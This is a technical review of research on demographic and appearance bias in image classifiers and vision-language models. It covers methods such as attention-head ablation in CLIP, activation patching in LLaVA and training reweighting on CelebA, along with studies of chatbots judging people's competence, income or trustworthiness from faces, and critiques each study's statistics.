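*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) requires no labelled pictures. A user describes the classifier's task in words, and a language model, Llama 3.1, proposes attributes that might affect its accuracy. For a smile detector, these included lighting, glasses, skin tone and age. The language model also writes a caption for each combination, such as a smiling person with glasses, and a search engine or image database supplies 20 pictures for each caption. The bias score is the classifier's accuracy on pictures with one value of the attribute minus its average accuracy on the other values. If a classifier detects high cheekbones in 18 of 20 smiling people and 12 of 20 angry ones, the score for smiling is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

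The researchers tested the method on FaceXFormer, a recent face classifier, and used CelebA's labels to work out which biases the method should find. With pictures from Bing, it found 12 per cent of these biases, reported another 7 per cent in the wrong direction, and missed 81 per cent. An earlier method, which looks for recurring words in captions of a classifier's mistakes, found 4.5 per cent, though it also reported fewer in the wrong direction.

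Most of the misses happened before any testing, because the language model never proposed 71 per cent of the known biases. The tests were also unreliable. When the method detected a known bias, it got the direction right only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

One reason is that the retrieved pictures often didn't match their captions. A vision-language model classified only 46 per cent of the Bing pictures as showing both the requested label and attribute. If the search for an angry person with high cheekbones returns someone without them, the method counts the classifier's correct answer as an error.

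The samples are also very small for a threshold of 5 percentage points, the difference that Guimard and colleagues count as a bias. In a group of 20 pictures, one picture accounts for 5 points. If a classifier were right 80 per cent of the time regardless of the attribute, two groups of that size would still differ by more than 5 points over half the time. About 69 per cent of the biases the method detected with Bing's pictures had no counterpart in CelebA's labels. The researchers count these as new discoveries. Some may be, but many could be due to chance or bad retrieval.

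Classifier-to-Bias still uses a list of attributes, but a language model writes it, so the language model's stereotypes can determine what the method tests. The list is unlikely to include a bias that nobody has written about. The method also tests one attribute at a time, so it would miss attributes that have little effect alone but a larger effect together, although a user could in principle ask for combinations.

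Naming the attributes in advance makes the results easy to read, but a clear name can still be misleading. For example, the language model generated "age" as a possible bias of the classifier for "young", and the test showed a strong effect, even though age is what that classifier is supposed to detect.

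## Experiments that alter or retrain the model

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information about gender or blond hair in its embedding by switching off the part of the network that carries that information and seeing whether the output changes. They can also retrain a classifier so that an attribute no longer helps it, but it may then rely on a different attribute.

### Attention heads in CLIP

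CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, cuts the picture into 256 patches and processes them in layers, each with several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the patches, uses those weights to combine their information, and adds the result to a running total that eventually becomes the embedding. Because the embedding is a sum of contributions, a researcher can alter the contribution of a single head.

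Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for attention heads that carry information about gender or age in a version of CLIP with 384 heads. For each head, they averaged its contribution over all the photographs of a profession and compared the average with CLIP's embeddings of phrases such as "masculine face", "elderly" and "physician". They suspected a head if its average contribution pointed clearly towards one demographic group and had some connection with the profession. They then replaced the suspected head's contribution to each picture with its average over all pictures, so that the head added the same thing every time and could no longer help to tell a woman from a man.

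In the test, CLIP had to name the profession shown in each of 25,416 photographs from the FACET benchmark. The photographs covered 42 professions, including doctor, nurse and dancer. CLIP's answers differed significantly between men and women in 19 professions and between age groups in 7. The researchers measured the disparity with Cramér's *V*, which ranges from 0, when the answers have the same distribution in every group, to 1, when group and answer are as closely linked as possible.

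| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Disparity (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 (gender) |
| Four suspected gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 (gender) |
| Four random heads | 64.16% | 0.381 (gender) |
| None | 64.30% | 0.224 (age) |
| Three suspected age heads | 64.50% | 0.222 (age) |
| Three random heads | 63.87% | 0.226 (age) |

Switching off the suspected gender heads lowered the gender disparity by 5 per cent. The disparity did not change when randomly chosen heads from the same layers were switched off instead, averaged over ten draws, so the reduction was not just a result of damaging the network.

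Yasser and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular. They chose the two thresholds for suspecting a head by trying 2,400 combinations on the same photographs used in the test, and kept the combination that lowered *V* the most without lowering accuracy. This selection guaranteed that accuracy would not fall. The fall in *V* was more than nine times the standard deviation among the random draws, so it is probably real, but it might be smaller on new photographs.

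The effect on doctors was much larger than the average. CLIP originally recognised 24 of the 179 female doctors and labelled 140 of them as nurses. With the four heads turned off, it recognised 53 and labelled 99 as nurses, while its accuracy on male doctors hardly changed. One head in the last layer was responsible for most of this. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, presumably because the same heads had helped CLIP recognise them. Of the 19 professions with a gender disparity, accuracy rose in 11 and fell in 7.

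The experiment shows that CLIP uses these heads and that they carry something related to gender, but not which visual attributes they respond to. The most influential head could be responding to long hair, make-up, earrings or all of these, and switching it off also removes whatever else it carries. Lengthening the hair in a doctor's portrait, with the head on and then off, would test whether the head responds to hair length.

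Age was harder to locate. CLIP recognised 89 per cent of young guards but only 45 per cent of older ones, and switching off the three age heads left the figure for older guards unchanged. Information about age may be spread over many heads, much as information about a group was spread over the nine weak attributes discussed earlier. Yasser and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the ranking method is worse at finding age.

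### Replacing activations in LLaVA and other chatbots

A chatbot that accepts pictures joins an image encoder to a language model, so its bias could arise in either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, examined eight such models, including versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They asked each model twice about a photograph, for example whether it showed a female doctor, naming the person's labelled gender the first time and the opposite gender the second. During the second run, they altered one layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, by mixing in 40 per cent of the activations from the first run. They then measured how much this changed the model's tendency to answer "yes".

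In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, replacing activations in the first language layer accounted for about a third of the total effect of reversing the gender word, and replacing those in the last language layer accounted for about two thirds. Some effect in the language layers is expected, since only the words of the question had changed.

The results for the image layers are harder to believe. LLaVA's image encoder receives the photograph but not the question, so its activations should be identical in both runs, and exchanging them should have no effect. In the main test of InstructBLIP, the effect of the image layers was indeed almost exactly zero. In LLaVA-1.5, however, they appeared to account for about a third of the total effect, and the figure was nearly the same in every image layer. This looks more like an artefact of the procedure than a bias in how LLaVA processes images of people.

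Zhao and colleagues also varied the skin tone, hair type and hair colour mentioned in the question. The next table gives the result for each attribute alone, in the smaller version of each model. Zhao and colleagues label each figure as the value for the changed description minus the value for the original.

| Attribute | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.62 |
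| Skin tone | +0.04 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Hair type | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Hair colour | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.38 |

For combinations, the paper gives the total effect on the model's answer:

| Attributes in the question | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, occupation | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.31 |
| Gender, occupation, skin tone | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Gender, occupation, skin tone, hair colour, hair type | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
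| Gender, skin tone | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Gender, hair colour | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Gender, hair type | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Skin tone, hair colour, hair type | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.04 |

Gender had the largest effect of any single attribute in all three models, and skin tone had much effect only in LLaVA-NeXT. Adding skin and hair to a question about gender and occupation made the effect slightly larger in LLaVA-1.5, slightly smaller in LLaVA-NeXT and clearly smaller in InstructBLIP.

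If the attributes acted separately, the effect of a combination should be close to the sum of the single effects. In InstructBLIP, the single effects of skin tone, hair type and hair colour add up to −0.39, but the three together had an effect of only −0.04. In LLaVA-1.5, the sum is −0.13 and the combined effect is −0.26. The tables of single and combined effects may use different scales, which weakens the evidence that the models treat these attributes as a bundle. Gender is strongly positive in the single-effects table, yet every combination that includes it is negative in the other, and the paper doesn't explain why.

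Even a clear result would show only how the model responds to words, because the photographs stayed the same. A chatbot could respond to the phrase "dark skin" in a question but not to dark skin in a picture, or the reverse.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the layers with the largest effects were the best places to reduce bias. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time and found a correlation of 0.33 between a layer's effect and the change in the bias score, which is hardly distinguishable from zero with only six layers. The bias score is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so a model so damaged that it always answered "no" would look unbiased. The direction of the change is also unclear, because the paper describes positive changes as reductions in bias, but its formula subtracts the old score from the new one, which would make them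 increases.

### Giving some training faces more weight

Researchers can change what a classifier relies on by retraining it, without finding the responsible part of the network. In their study of component-based fairness, Liu and colleagues aimed for equal treatment across five facial attributes in CelebA: big lips, arched eyebrows, a big nose, a double chin and no beard. They tried to shrink the 17-point average gap in recognising "attractive" faces described in the first section.

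The method gives each training picture a weight and adjusts the weights at each step of training. It first makes a trial update of the classifier and measures the gaps on small sets of faces, half with a given attribute and half without. It then finds weights that would have made the gaps smaller and repeats the update with them.

Twenty faces give only a rough estimate of a gap, so the researchers added a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. In CelebA it linked big noses to double chins and to beards, for example. It corrects the estimates by means of Bayes' rule:

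P(labelled attractive | big nose) = P(labelled attractive) × P(big nose | labelled attractive) / P(big nose)

Suppose the classifier labels half of all faces attractive. If 24 per cent of all faces have a big nose, but only 12 per cent of those labelled attractive do, a person with a big nose has a 25 per cent chance of being labelled attractive (0.5 × 0.12 / 0.24).

The table shows the results for "attractive". In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the protected attributes, and the classifier learns to prevent accurate predictions. FORML, an earlier method, reweights pictures to improve fairness but does not use a Bayesian network.

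| Training method | Accuracy | Average gap, five facial attributes | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 16.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Random weights | 79.9% | 13.6 points | 30.7 points |
| FORML | 80.0% | 12.7 points | 26.8 points |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 18.9 points | 32.2 points |
| With Bayesian network | 80.1% | 10.8 points | 22.0 points |

The new method did best, without losing accuracy. But random weights achieved more than half of its improvement on the facial attributes. The paper gives no range over repeated runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment meant to isolate the Bayesian network's contribution is uninformative because its figures are identical to those the paper gives for two rival methods. For smiles, the average gap fell from 4.6 to 3.9 points in one of the paper's tables and from 5.1 to 2.5 in another, apparently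 because one table has two columns swapped.

The gap between men and women also shrank, although the method never used gender labels. Beards are closely tied to gender in CelebA, so a classifier that treats bearded and beardless people more equally will tend to treat men and women more equally. These gaps are differences in error, so they don't measure how much weight the classifier gives to a nose or a beard. The labels for face shape are also among the least reliable in CelebA.

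### Discounting many attributes at once

Liu and colleagues had to choose their five attributes in advance. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, who also developed FaceX, avoided this in a later method, *MAVias* (2025), which they tested on classifying blond hair, among other tasks. An image-tagging program describes each training picture with words from a vocabulary of 4,585 tags, such as "business suit", "tie" and "stare". A language model, GPT-4o, flags tags as irrelevant to the label, and a vision-language model turns those tags into an embedding.

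During training, a small extra layer uses the embedding of irrelevant tags to produce its own score, which the program adds to the classifier's score:

*s* = *s*(classifier) + *s*(tags)

The size of each update depends on the error that remains in the total score. Suppose a new classifier gives every picture a score of 0. For a blonde woman in a dress, the tags alone give a score of 3, so the probability of "blond" is already 95 per cent and the remaining error is 5 per cent. For a blond man in a suit, the tags give −3 and the error is 95 per cent. The man's picture therefore produces an update about twenty times as large as the woman's, and his hair is the main thing he shares with other blond people. After training, the researchers discard the extra layer and keep the classifier.

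The model was trained, without labels for the bias, on CelebA pictures in which hair colour matched gender 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on people who broke this pattern was 87.1 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the best earlier method that also needed no such labels. The gain is small, given that each figure varied by about 2 points between runs.

The method had a much larger advantage in a second test, in which Sarridis and colleagues grouped the pictures by whether they had any of the tags associated with higher accuracy in an ordinary classifier. The method's accuracy on the worst group was 66.7 per cent, against 31.5 per cent for the best rival. However, the tags that defined the groups came from the method itself, so the test favoured it.

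The tags associated with blond hair included "woman", "dress", "smile", "selfie" and "curl". The method discounts all the irrelevant tags together, so an improvement shows that the ordinary classifier relied on one or more of them, or on something correlated with them, but does not identify which. On CelebA, the language model recognised only 75 per cent of the tags that people judged relevant, so the method may sometimes discount an attribute that the classifier should use.

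### Removing a direction from an embedding

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) left CLIP unchanged and altered its embeddings with a method called Select-and-Project. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 parts and selected the 16 that differed most between pictures of men and women. A simple classifier then combined these 16 into a single direction for gender. Finally, they removed each embedding's component along that direction, the same operation Balakrishnan and colleagues used to separate hair length from gender in generated faces.

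To test this, the researchers searched CelebA for hair colours and compared the shares of men and women in the top 500 results with their shares in the whole collection. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the shares are the same. In a collection with equal numbers of men and women, a divergence of 0.114 would mean that about 27 per cent of the results showed one gender and 73 per cent the other. The last column of the table shows how well the embeddings still distinguished hair colours in the worst-performing group, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

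| Treatment of the embeddings | Divergence | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Remove the combined gender direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Remove all 16 selected parts | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Ordinary sparse-autoencoder method | 0.260 | 0.521 |

Removing the single direction reduced the imbalance by about 30 per cent and left the information about hair almost intact. Removing all 16 parts reduced the imbalance more, but also destroyed much of that information. Bărbălau and colleagues explain that the parts carry something like "human and male", which includes features such as hair and eyes, rather than gender alone. Combining the parts into one direction roughly subtracts the male parts from the female ones, which cancels out what they share.

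The paper's main claim is that Select-and-Project gives an improvement by a factor of up to 3.2, but this is relative to the ordinary sparse-autoencoder method, which did worse than leaving the embeddings unchanged. Two simpler methods that alter the search phrase instead of the picture's embedding did slightly better than Select-and-Project on CelebA, with divergences of 0.071 and 0.059. But on FairFace, where the searches used stereotyped phrases such as "burglar", both made the imbalance much worse, while Select-and-Project reduced it from 0.130 to 0.048.

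### Whether a model replaces one attribute with another

Switching off a head in a finished model gives the rest of the network no chance to adapt. Retraining does. Suppose a linear model predicts a "female" score from lipstick and mascara, measured on the same scale, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.1, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.7. If an engineer removes lipstick from the input and fits the model again by least squares, the coefficient for mascara becomes

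0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52

Without lipstick in the model, mascara's coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because mascara is correlated with lipstick and its coefficient now also reflects lipstick's effect. If the two attributes were uncorrelated, the coefficient would stay at 0.1.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same kind of substitution in image networks, where methods that reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. They found this on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a set of artificial pictures they built in which both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. The paper's appendix specifies 4,000 training pictures for each of the two types. Of the 4,000 urban cars, 3,610 have both an urban background and an urban object, and only 10 have neither.

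Later results on UrbanCars show that testing for one shortcut can be misleading. Sarridis and colleagues report that an earlier method, which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, lost 8 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading but 40 when the background and the object both were. Their own method lost 4 points for the background, 2 for the object and 7 for both. Substitution is therefore avoidable, at least if a method discounts both shortcuts at once.

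The evidence on faces is less direct. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, state that reducing one bias often permits or intensifies others, and treat lipstick and heavy make-up as joint shortcuts for predicting gender in CelebA. They train a separate network to detect each shortcut, then penalise the gender classifier for sensitivity to what those networks detect. They report gains of up to 8 per cent in worst-group accuracy across their datasets. These gains suggest that treating correlated attributes together helps, but they don't show whether removing lipstick alone would have made the classifier rely more on other make-up.

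*BiasEdit* (2026) describes a smile classifier trained on CelebA pictures in which smiling was correlated with being young and female. It was right for 96.6 per cent of similar test pictures, but for only 46.9 per cent in the worst group. The best of three earlier methods raised accuracy in that group to 51.8 per cent, and another lowered it to 34.8 per cent. The latter method's accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell to 38 per cent, so it had probably ruined the classifier rather than caused substitution.

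Correlated attributes can also cause problems when training reweights images. Liu and colleagues point out that beardless people in CelebA are less likely to have big noses. Giving beardless faces more weight therefore also gives more weight to faces without big noses, and the classifier may get worse at judging people with big noses. Their Bayesian network is meant to limit this, but they report only the average gap across attributes, which could fall even if the gap for noses grew.

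*Let Samples Speak* (2025) compares ordinary and debiased versions of a CelebA classifier for which hair colour was a shortcut. The ordinary version's attention map highlighted the hair, while the debiased version's highlighted the face. This shift may be what the method was designed to produce, and the face may well be the better place to look. But the face is also where people wear lipstick and mascara, so the debiased version could be relying more on make-up. Testing both versions on matched images with and without make-up would show whether it does.

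## How vision-language models judge people by appearance

A vision-language model can rate people without being trained specifically to do so. A user can upload a portrait, ask a chatbot whether the person looks honest or which of two people to hire, and often get an answer. An answer about honesty is a character judgement, a guess from appearance about something a photograph can't show. Because the photographs don't come with correct answers, researchers can't calculate error rates as they do for gender classifiers. Instead, they compare the model's answers with people's first impressions, or change something in a picture and record how the answer changes.

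The early evidence was mixed. In *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines Is Not Predictive of Appearance Bias in the Wild*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) trained a model to predict people's first impressions of faces from the embeddings of FaceNet, a face recognition network. The model could predict impressions of faces that psychologists had manipulated, but not of randomly generated ones. Its scores for how competent politicians looked did not correlate significantly with their vote shares, although human ratings had in psychological studies. But FaceNet had only learned to tell people apart, while vision-language models also learn from text, which can contain its writers' impressions of people.

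### Agreement with human first impressions

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, looked for such impressions in 43 versions of CLIP. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces that people had rated on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness, with at least 30 raters per face. CLIP does not answer questions, so the researchers compared its embeddings of faces and phrases. A face's score for "outgoing" was

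cos(face, "a photo of someone who is outgoing") − cos(face, "a photo of someone who is shy")

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then checked how closely CLIP's ranking of the faces matched the human ranking.

CLIP and the human raters agreed most on visible attributes such as gender, age and happiness. In general, the more the raters agreed with one another about an attribute, the more closely CLIP agreed with them. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns a bias to the extent that a society shares it.

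Models can't predict the noise in ratings on which people disagree, but this probably explains only a small part of the pattern, because averaging over 30 people removes most of the noise. Even if the scores of any two raters correlated at only 0.1, a model that captured the raters' shared opinion perfectly would still correlate at about 0.88 with the average rating.

The amount of training data also mattered. For 17 of the 34 attributes, CLIP models trained on about 400 million captioned pictures matched human ratings clearly better than models trained on 80 million. A further increase to 2.3 billion made little difference, except for a few attributes such as trustworthiness and sexuality. Wolfe and colleagues infer that models learn the subtler biases only from the largest collections. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because with 34 attributes and a 5 per cent threshold, chance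 alone would make one or two differences look significant unless the threshold were stricter to allow for the number of tests.

As with the networks that Daube and colleagues tested, CLIP's agreement with people does not show which visual attributes it relies on. Researchers have to change the pictures to find out.

### Expression, lighting and age

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested one version of CLIP on 18,000 generated faces from an existing collection. The collection's creators had turned each of 100 random faces into six people, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (Asian, Black and White). They then varied each person's age, smile, lighting and head position separately.

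Hausladen and colleagues compared the faces with words such as "friendly", "competent", "powerful" and "dishonest", drawn from two psychological theories of how people judge each other and grouped into eight dimensions. They subtracted the face's similarity to a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of a person", from each similarity score. Even the neutral phrases matched Asian women best and Black men worst.

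The researchers compared pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute and measured how much the score changed, in either direction. Expression changed the scores more than age, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Swapping one person for another of the same race and gender changed them the most.

This ranking depends on how widely the collection varied each attribute. Its expressions ran from a frown to a smile, and a narrower range might have put age ahead of expression. Smiling tended to raise a face's similarity to favourable character words and lower its similarity to unfavourable ones. Flat light raised a face's similarity to both, so it didn't make people look better or worse.

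When Black women frowned, they had the lowest CLIP scores of the six groups on seven of the eight dimensions. One of the seven was an unfavourable dimension, with words such as "dishonest" and "threatening", so CLIP did not simply match frowning Black women with bad traits. On competence, Black women had the lowest scores when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. The effect of smiling therefore depended on the race and gender of the face. Competence scores also fell with age for White women and more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly constant for men.

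The distinctive age patterns for Black women did not appear in two collections of real photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and the groups' scores overlapped much more. Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hid the patterns. Random differences alone are unlikely to have hidden them, because the study used 38,744 photographs from FairFace, and smiles unrelated to race, gender or age would mostly average out. Smiling or lighting may differ systematically between the groups in a way that offsets the patterns. The face generator may also have contributed to the patterns. Labelling the smiles in FairFace and adjusting for them would help distinguish these explanations.

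### Attractive and competent-looking faces

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested seven open vision-language models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. They used photographs of 462 people in identical clothes, with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds, and made a second version of each with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96 per cent of the people more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. The models answered 91 questions about each picture, each with two possible answers, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, or a doctor or a nurse. The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated each question, for about seven million prompts in total.

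The filter made a statistically significant difference in 83.8 per cent of the scenarios, averaged over the models. For 33 pairs of good and bad traits, the figure was 92.6 per cent, and the filtered faces nearly always did better. Only four of more than 200 significant results went the other way. (The abstract gives higher averages, 86.2 and 94.8 per cent, and Gulati and colleagues kept them in the abstract of the conference version. The lower figures come from the table of results.)

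These percentages measure how often the filter made a detectable difference, but that difference may have been small. With 462 faces in each condition, a shift of about a sixth of a standard deviation is enough to be statistically significant on the test used.

It is also unclear what the models responded to. Beauty filters usually smooth the skin and reshape several features at once, so clearer skin, larger eyes or a younger look could each account for the effect attributed to attractiveness. Filtering also widened the gap in how five of the seven models treated men and women, while it narrowed the gaps between racial groups in some models.

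Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) controlled the faces more tightly in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*. Psychologists had earlier asked people to rate many faces, calculated which shapes and textures made a face look competent or trustworthy, and altered computer-generated faces accordingly. Lehr and colleagues showed chatbots two versions of the same face, 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on these features, and asked which person was more competent, whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio.

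The table shows how often each model chose the face that was meant to look more competent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The faces in the closest pairs are 2 standard deviations apart.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, closest pairs | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
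| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

These results come from eight of the study's 13 experiments, and the other five tested only GPT-4o. When Lehr and colleagues asked which person was more trustworthy, GPT-4o chose the more trustworthy-looking face in 73 per cent of trials. When they asked which was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, it chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 69 per cent. GPT-4o did not answer every question, and the researchers had already dropped those it refused in a pilot.

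One of these experiments used photographs of ten macaques to test whether GPT-4o would extend its judgements to faces unlike any it had seen rated. It chose the monkey that people considered nicer as more trustworthy in 66 per cent of 150 trials. But the trials consisted of 25 pairs, each shown six times. If GPT-4o gave the same answer each time it saw a pair, it agreed with people on 16 or 17 of the 25, and random guessing would do at least that well between 5 and 12 per cent of the time. The experiments with human faces also repeated their pairs, but most of those results are too far from chance for the repetition to matter much.

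Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the expected face in about 63 per cent of the competence trials, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o, and suggest that the model amplifies human bias. They also raise the possibility that the model is more uniform than people are. People disagree with one another, while a model trained on many people's writing may reflect something like their average opinion. If 25 people each had a 63 per cent chance of choosing the expected face and decided by majority vote, the panel would choose it about 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o could therefore look much more biased than one person without having a stronger preference than people have collectively. Even so, an employer who puts every application through the same chatbot removes the protection that disagreement between human recruiters gives to applicants whose faces are judged unfavourably.

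The prompts also told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain, and gave them no information except the faces. The results show that the models will base a hiring recommendation on a face when they have nothing else, but not how much the face would matter if they also had a CV.

People also tend to see the more competent-looking faces in this set as more masculine. A chatbot that prefers these faces may therefore favour masculine-looking applicants, even if its developers have trained it not to favour men openly. Competent looks would then be a proxy for gender, and a test that only compared applicants with male and female names would miss this bias.

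### Race and gender in edited photographs

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots both kinds of task, with and without other information about the person. They collected 48 real photographs of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They then used Google's image editor to make ten versions of each face, one for each combination of two genders and five races (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White). The clothes, pose and background stayed almost the same.

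In the first task, models compared two versions of the same photograph and chose the person who probably earned more, was more educated, or would be more comfortable to ask for directions. The ten groups form 45 pairings. The table shows how often, on average, models chose the preferred group in a pairing. A rate of 50 per cent would mean no preference.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
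|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| More educated | 92% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| More comfortable to approach | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |

The models generally chose men as the higher earners and women as more comfortable to approach. They also chose members of almost every other group as higher earners than Black women. However, the prompt had asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if such judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that chose a White man over a Black woman as the higher earner was following that instruction, so these results are poor evidence of how it would treat the two in ordinary use.

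The second task asked models to estimate the salary bracket or level of education of the person in a single picture, without mentioning society's stereotypes. The four models that gave usable answers all put men in higher salary brackets on average, and mostly put non-White people in lower brackets than White people. GPT-5 and Llama gave women higher levels of education on average, while Qwen gave men higher levels. But when Chen and colleagues accounted for the small sample of 48 photographs, the average gap between men and women was clearly different from zero in only one of the eight combinations of model and question, and the gaps between races were clearly different from zero in four.

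In the third task, the model received a portrait, an occupation and a short biography, and recommended a salary. Overall, race significantly affected Llama's recommendations, but neither race nor gender significantly affected GPT-5's or Gemini's. Chen and colleagues point out that effects in different occupations can cancel out. This may have happened with Gemini, for which 5 of 12 tests on individual occupations were significant at the 5 per cent level. Only one was significant for GPT-5, which is about what chance would produce.

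GPT-5 therefore strongly preferred one of two faces when it had nothing else to go on, but showed little detectable preference when it also had a biography. It chose the competent-looking face in 97 per cent of Lehr and colleagues' hiring and investment trials. The biography and the format probably each explain part of the difference. When two pictures differ only in the face, even a tiny weight on that difference can decide every choice, as it could in Twitter's cropping model. The same weight would hardly change a salary recommended for one person at a time.

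The experiment can't show which facial attributes mattered, because the editor changed a person's race by altering the skin and facial features together, and it could also adjust the hair. The results also depended partly on the editor. Chen and colleagues remade a quarter of the pictures with an OpenAI editor and repeated the salary-bracket question. The gap between men and women went in the same direction as before in all the comparable occupations for GPT-5, but in only half of them for Gemini and Qwen.

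They also compared Gemini's answers on their pictures with its answers on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs of different people. Gender differences in the salary answers, measured by how far each gender's answers departed from the overall pattern, were roughly twice as large on the ordinary photographs, probably because clothes and settings also varied with gender. In Hausladen and colleagues' study, by contrast, uncontrolled photographs made group differences harder to see. An audit that uses ordinary photographs can therefore overstate or understate a model's bias.

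### Clothing, hair and make-up

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) studied more specific features of appearance. They generated 500 faces of varied age, gender, ethnicity and body type, all without make-up, glasses or jewellery. They then used an image editor to make about 50 versions of each face, such as one with a beard and another with red lipstick, for a total of about 25,000 pictures. To save computing time, they tested only 34 of the edits, which left 15,726 edited pictures.

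Six open models answered 25 two-way questions about each picture, including wealthy or poor, honest or fraudulent, and stylish or unstylish. Each model answered each question 12 times, with the options in different orders. Let φ be the share of the 12 answers that were favourable. The signed bias shift of an edit is the average change in φ over all *N* combinations of face and question:

SBS = (1 / *N*) Σ [φ(edited picture) − φ(original picture)]

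Suppose a model calls a man wealthy in 6 of 12 answers and honest in 9 of 12. After the editor adds a beard, it calls him wealthy in 9 and honest in 9 again. The shares change by 0.25 and 0, so the signed bias shift for these two questions is their average, 0.125. The shift is an attribute weight measured on the share of favourable answers.

The next table shows the shift for each category of edit. The values in each column are averages over the groups named at the top, with every group weighted equally.

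| Category | Age groups | Body types | Ethnic groups | Genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing style | +0.052 | +0.046 | +0.042 | +0.042 |
| Facial hair | +0.042 | +0.042 | +0.041 | +0.041 |
| Glasses | +0.038 | +0.035 | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Make-up and lipstick | +0.037 | +0.039 | +0.037 | +0.037 |
| Facial tattoo | +0.024 | +0.015 | +0.012 | +0.013 |
| Hair length and colour | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.004 | +0.005 |
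| Piercings | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Caps and beanies | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Skin irregularities | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.021 | −0.020 |
| Hairstyle | −0.024 | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.023 |

A category average can hide large effects that cancel out. Averaged over the age groups, formal evening wear raised the share of favourable answers by 0.13 and worn or distressed clothing lowered it by 0.17, but the clothing average in the table is only +0.05. In the skin category, acne lowered the share by about 0.05, while freckles and moles had almost no effect. Some edits also had opposite effects on men and women. For example, long hair lowered the share by 0.021 for men and raised it by 0.006 for women.

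Kolli and colleagues report that about 15 of the 34 edits account for nearly 80 per cent of the total shift, regardless of direction. If every edit had mattered equally, 15 would have accounted for 44 per cent. The effects are concentrated, though less than the paper's subtitle, "A Few Human Visual Cues Drive Most Social Biases in MLLMs", suggests. (MLLMs are chatbots that accept pictures.) The nine clothing styles contribute roughly three fifths of the total shift, going by the averages for the three age groups.

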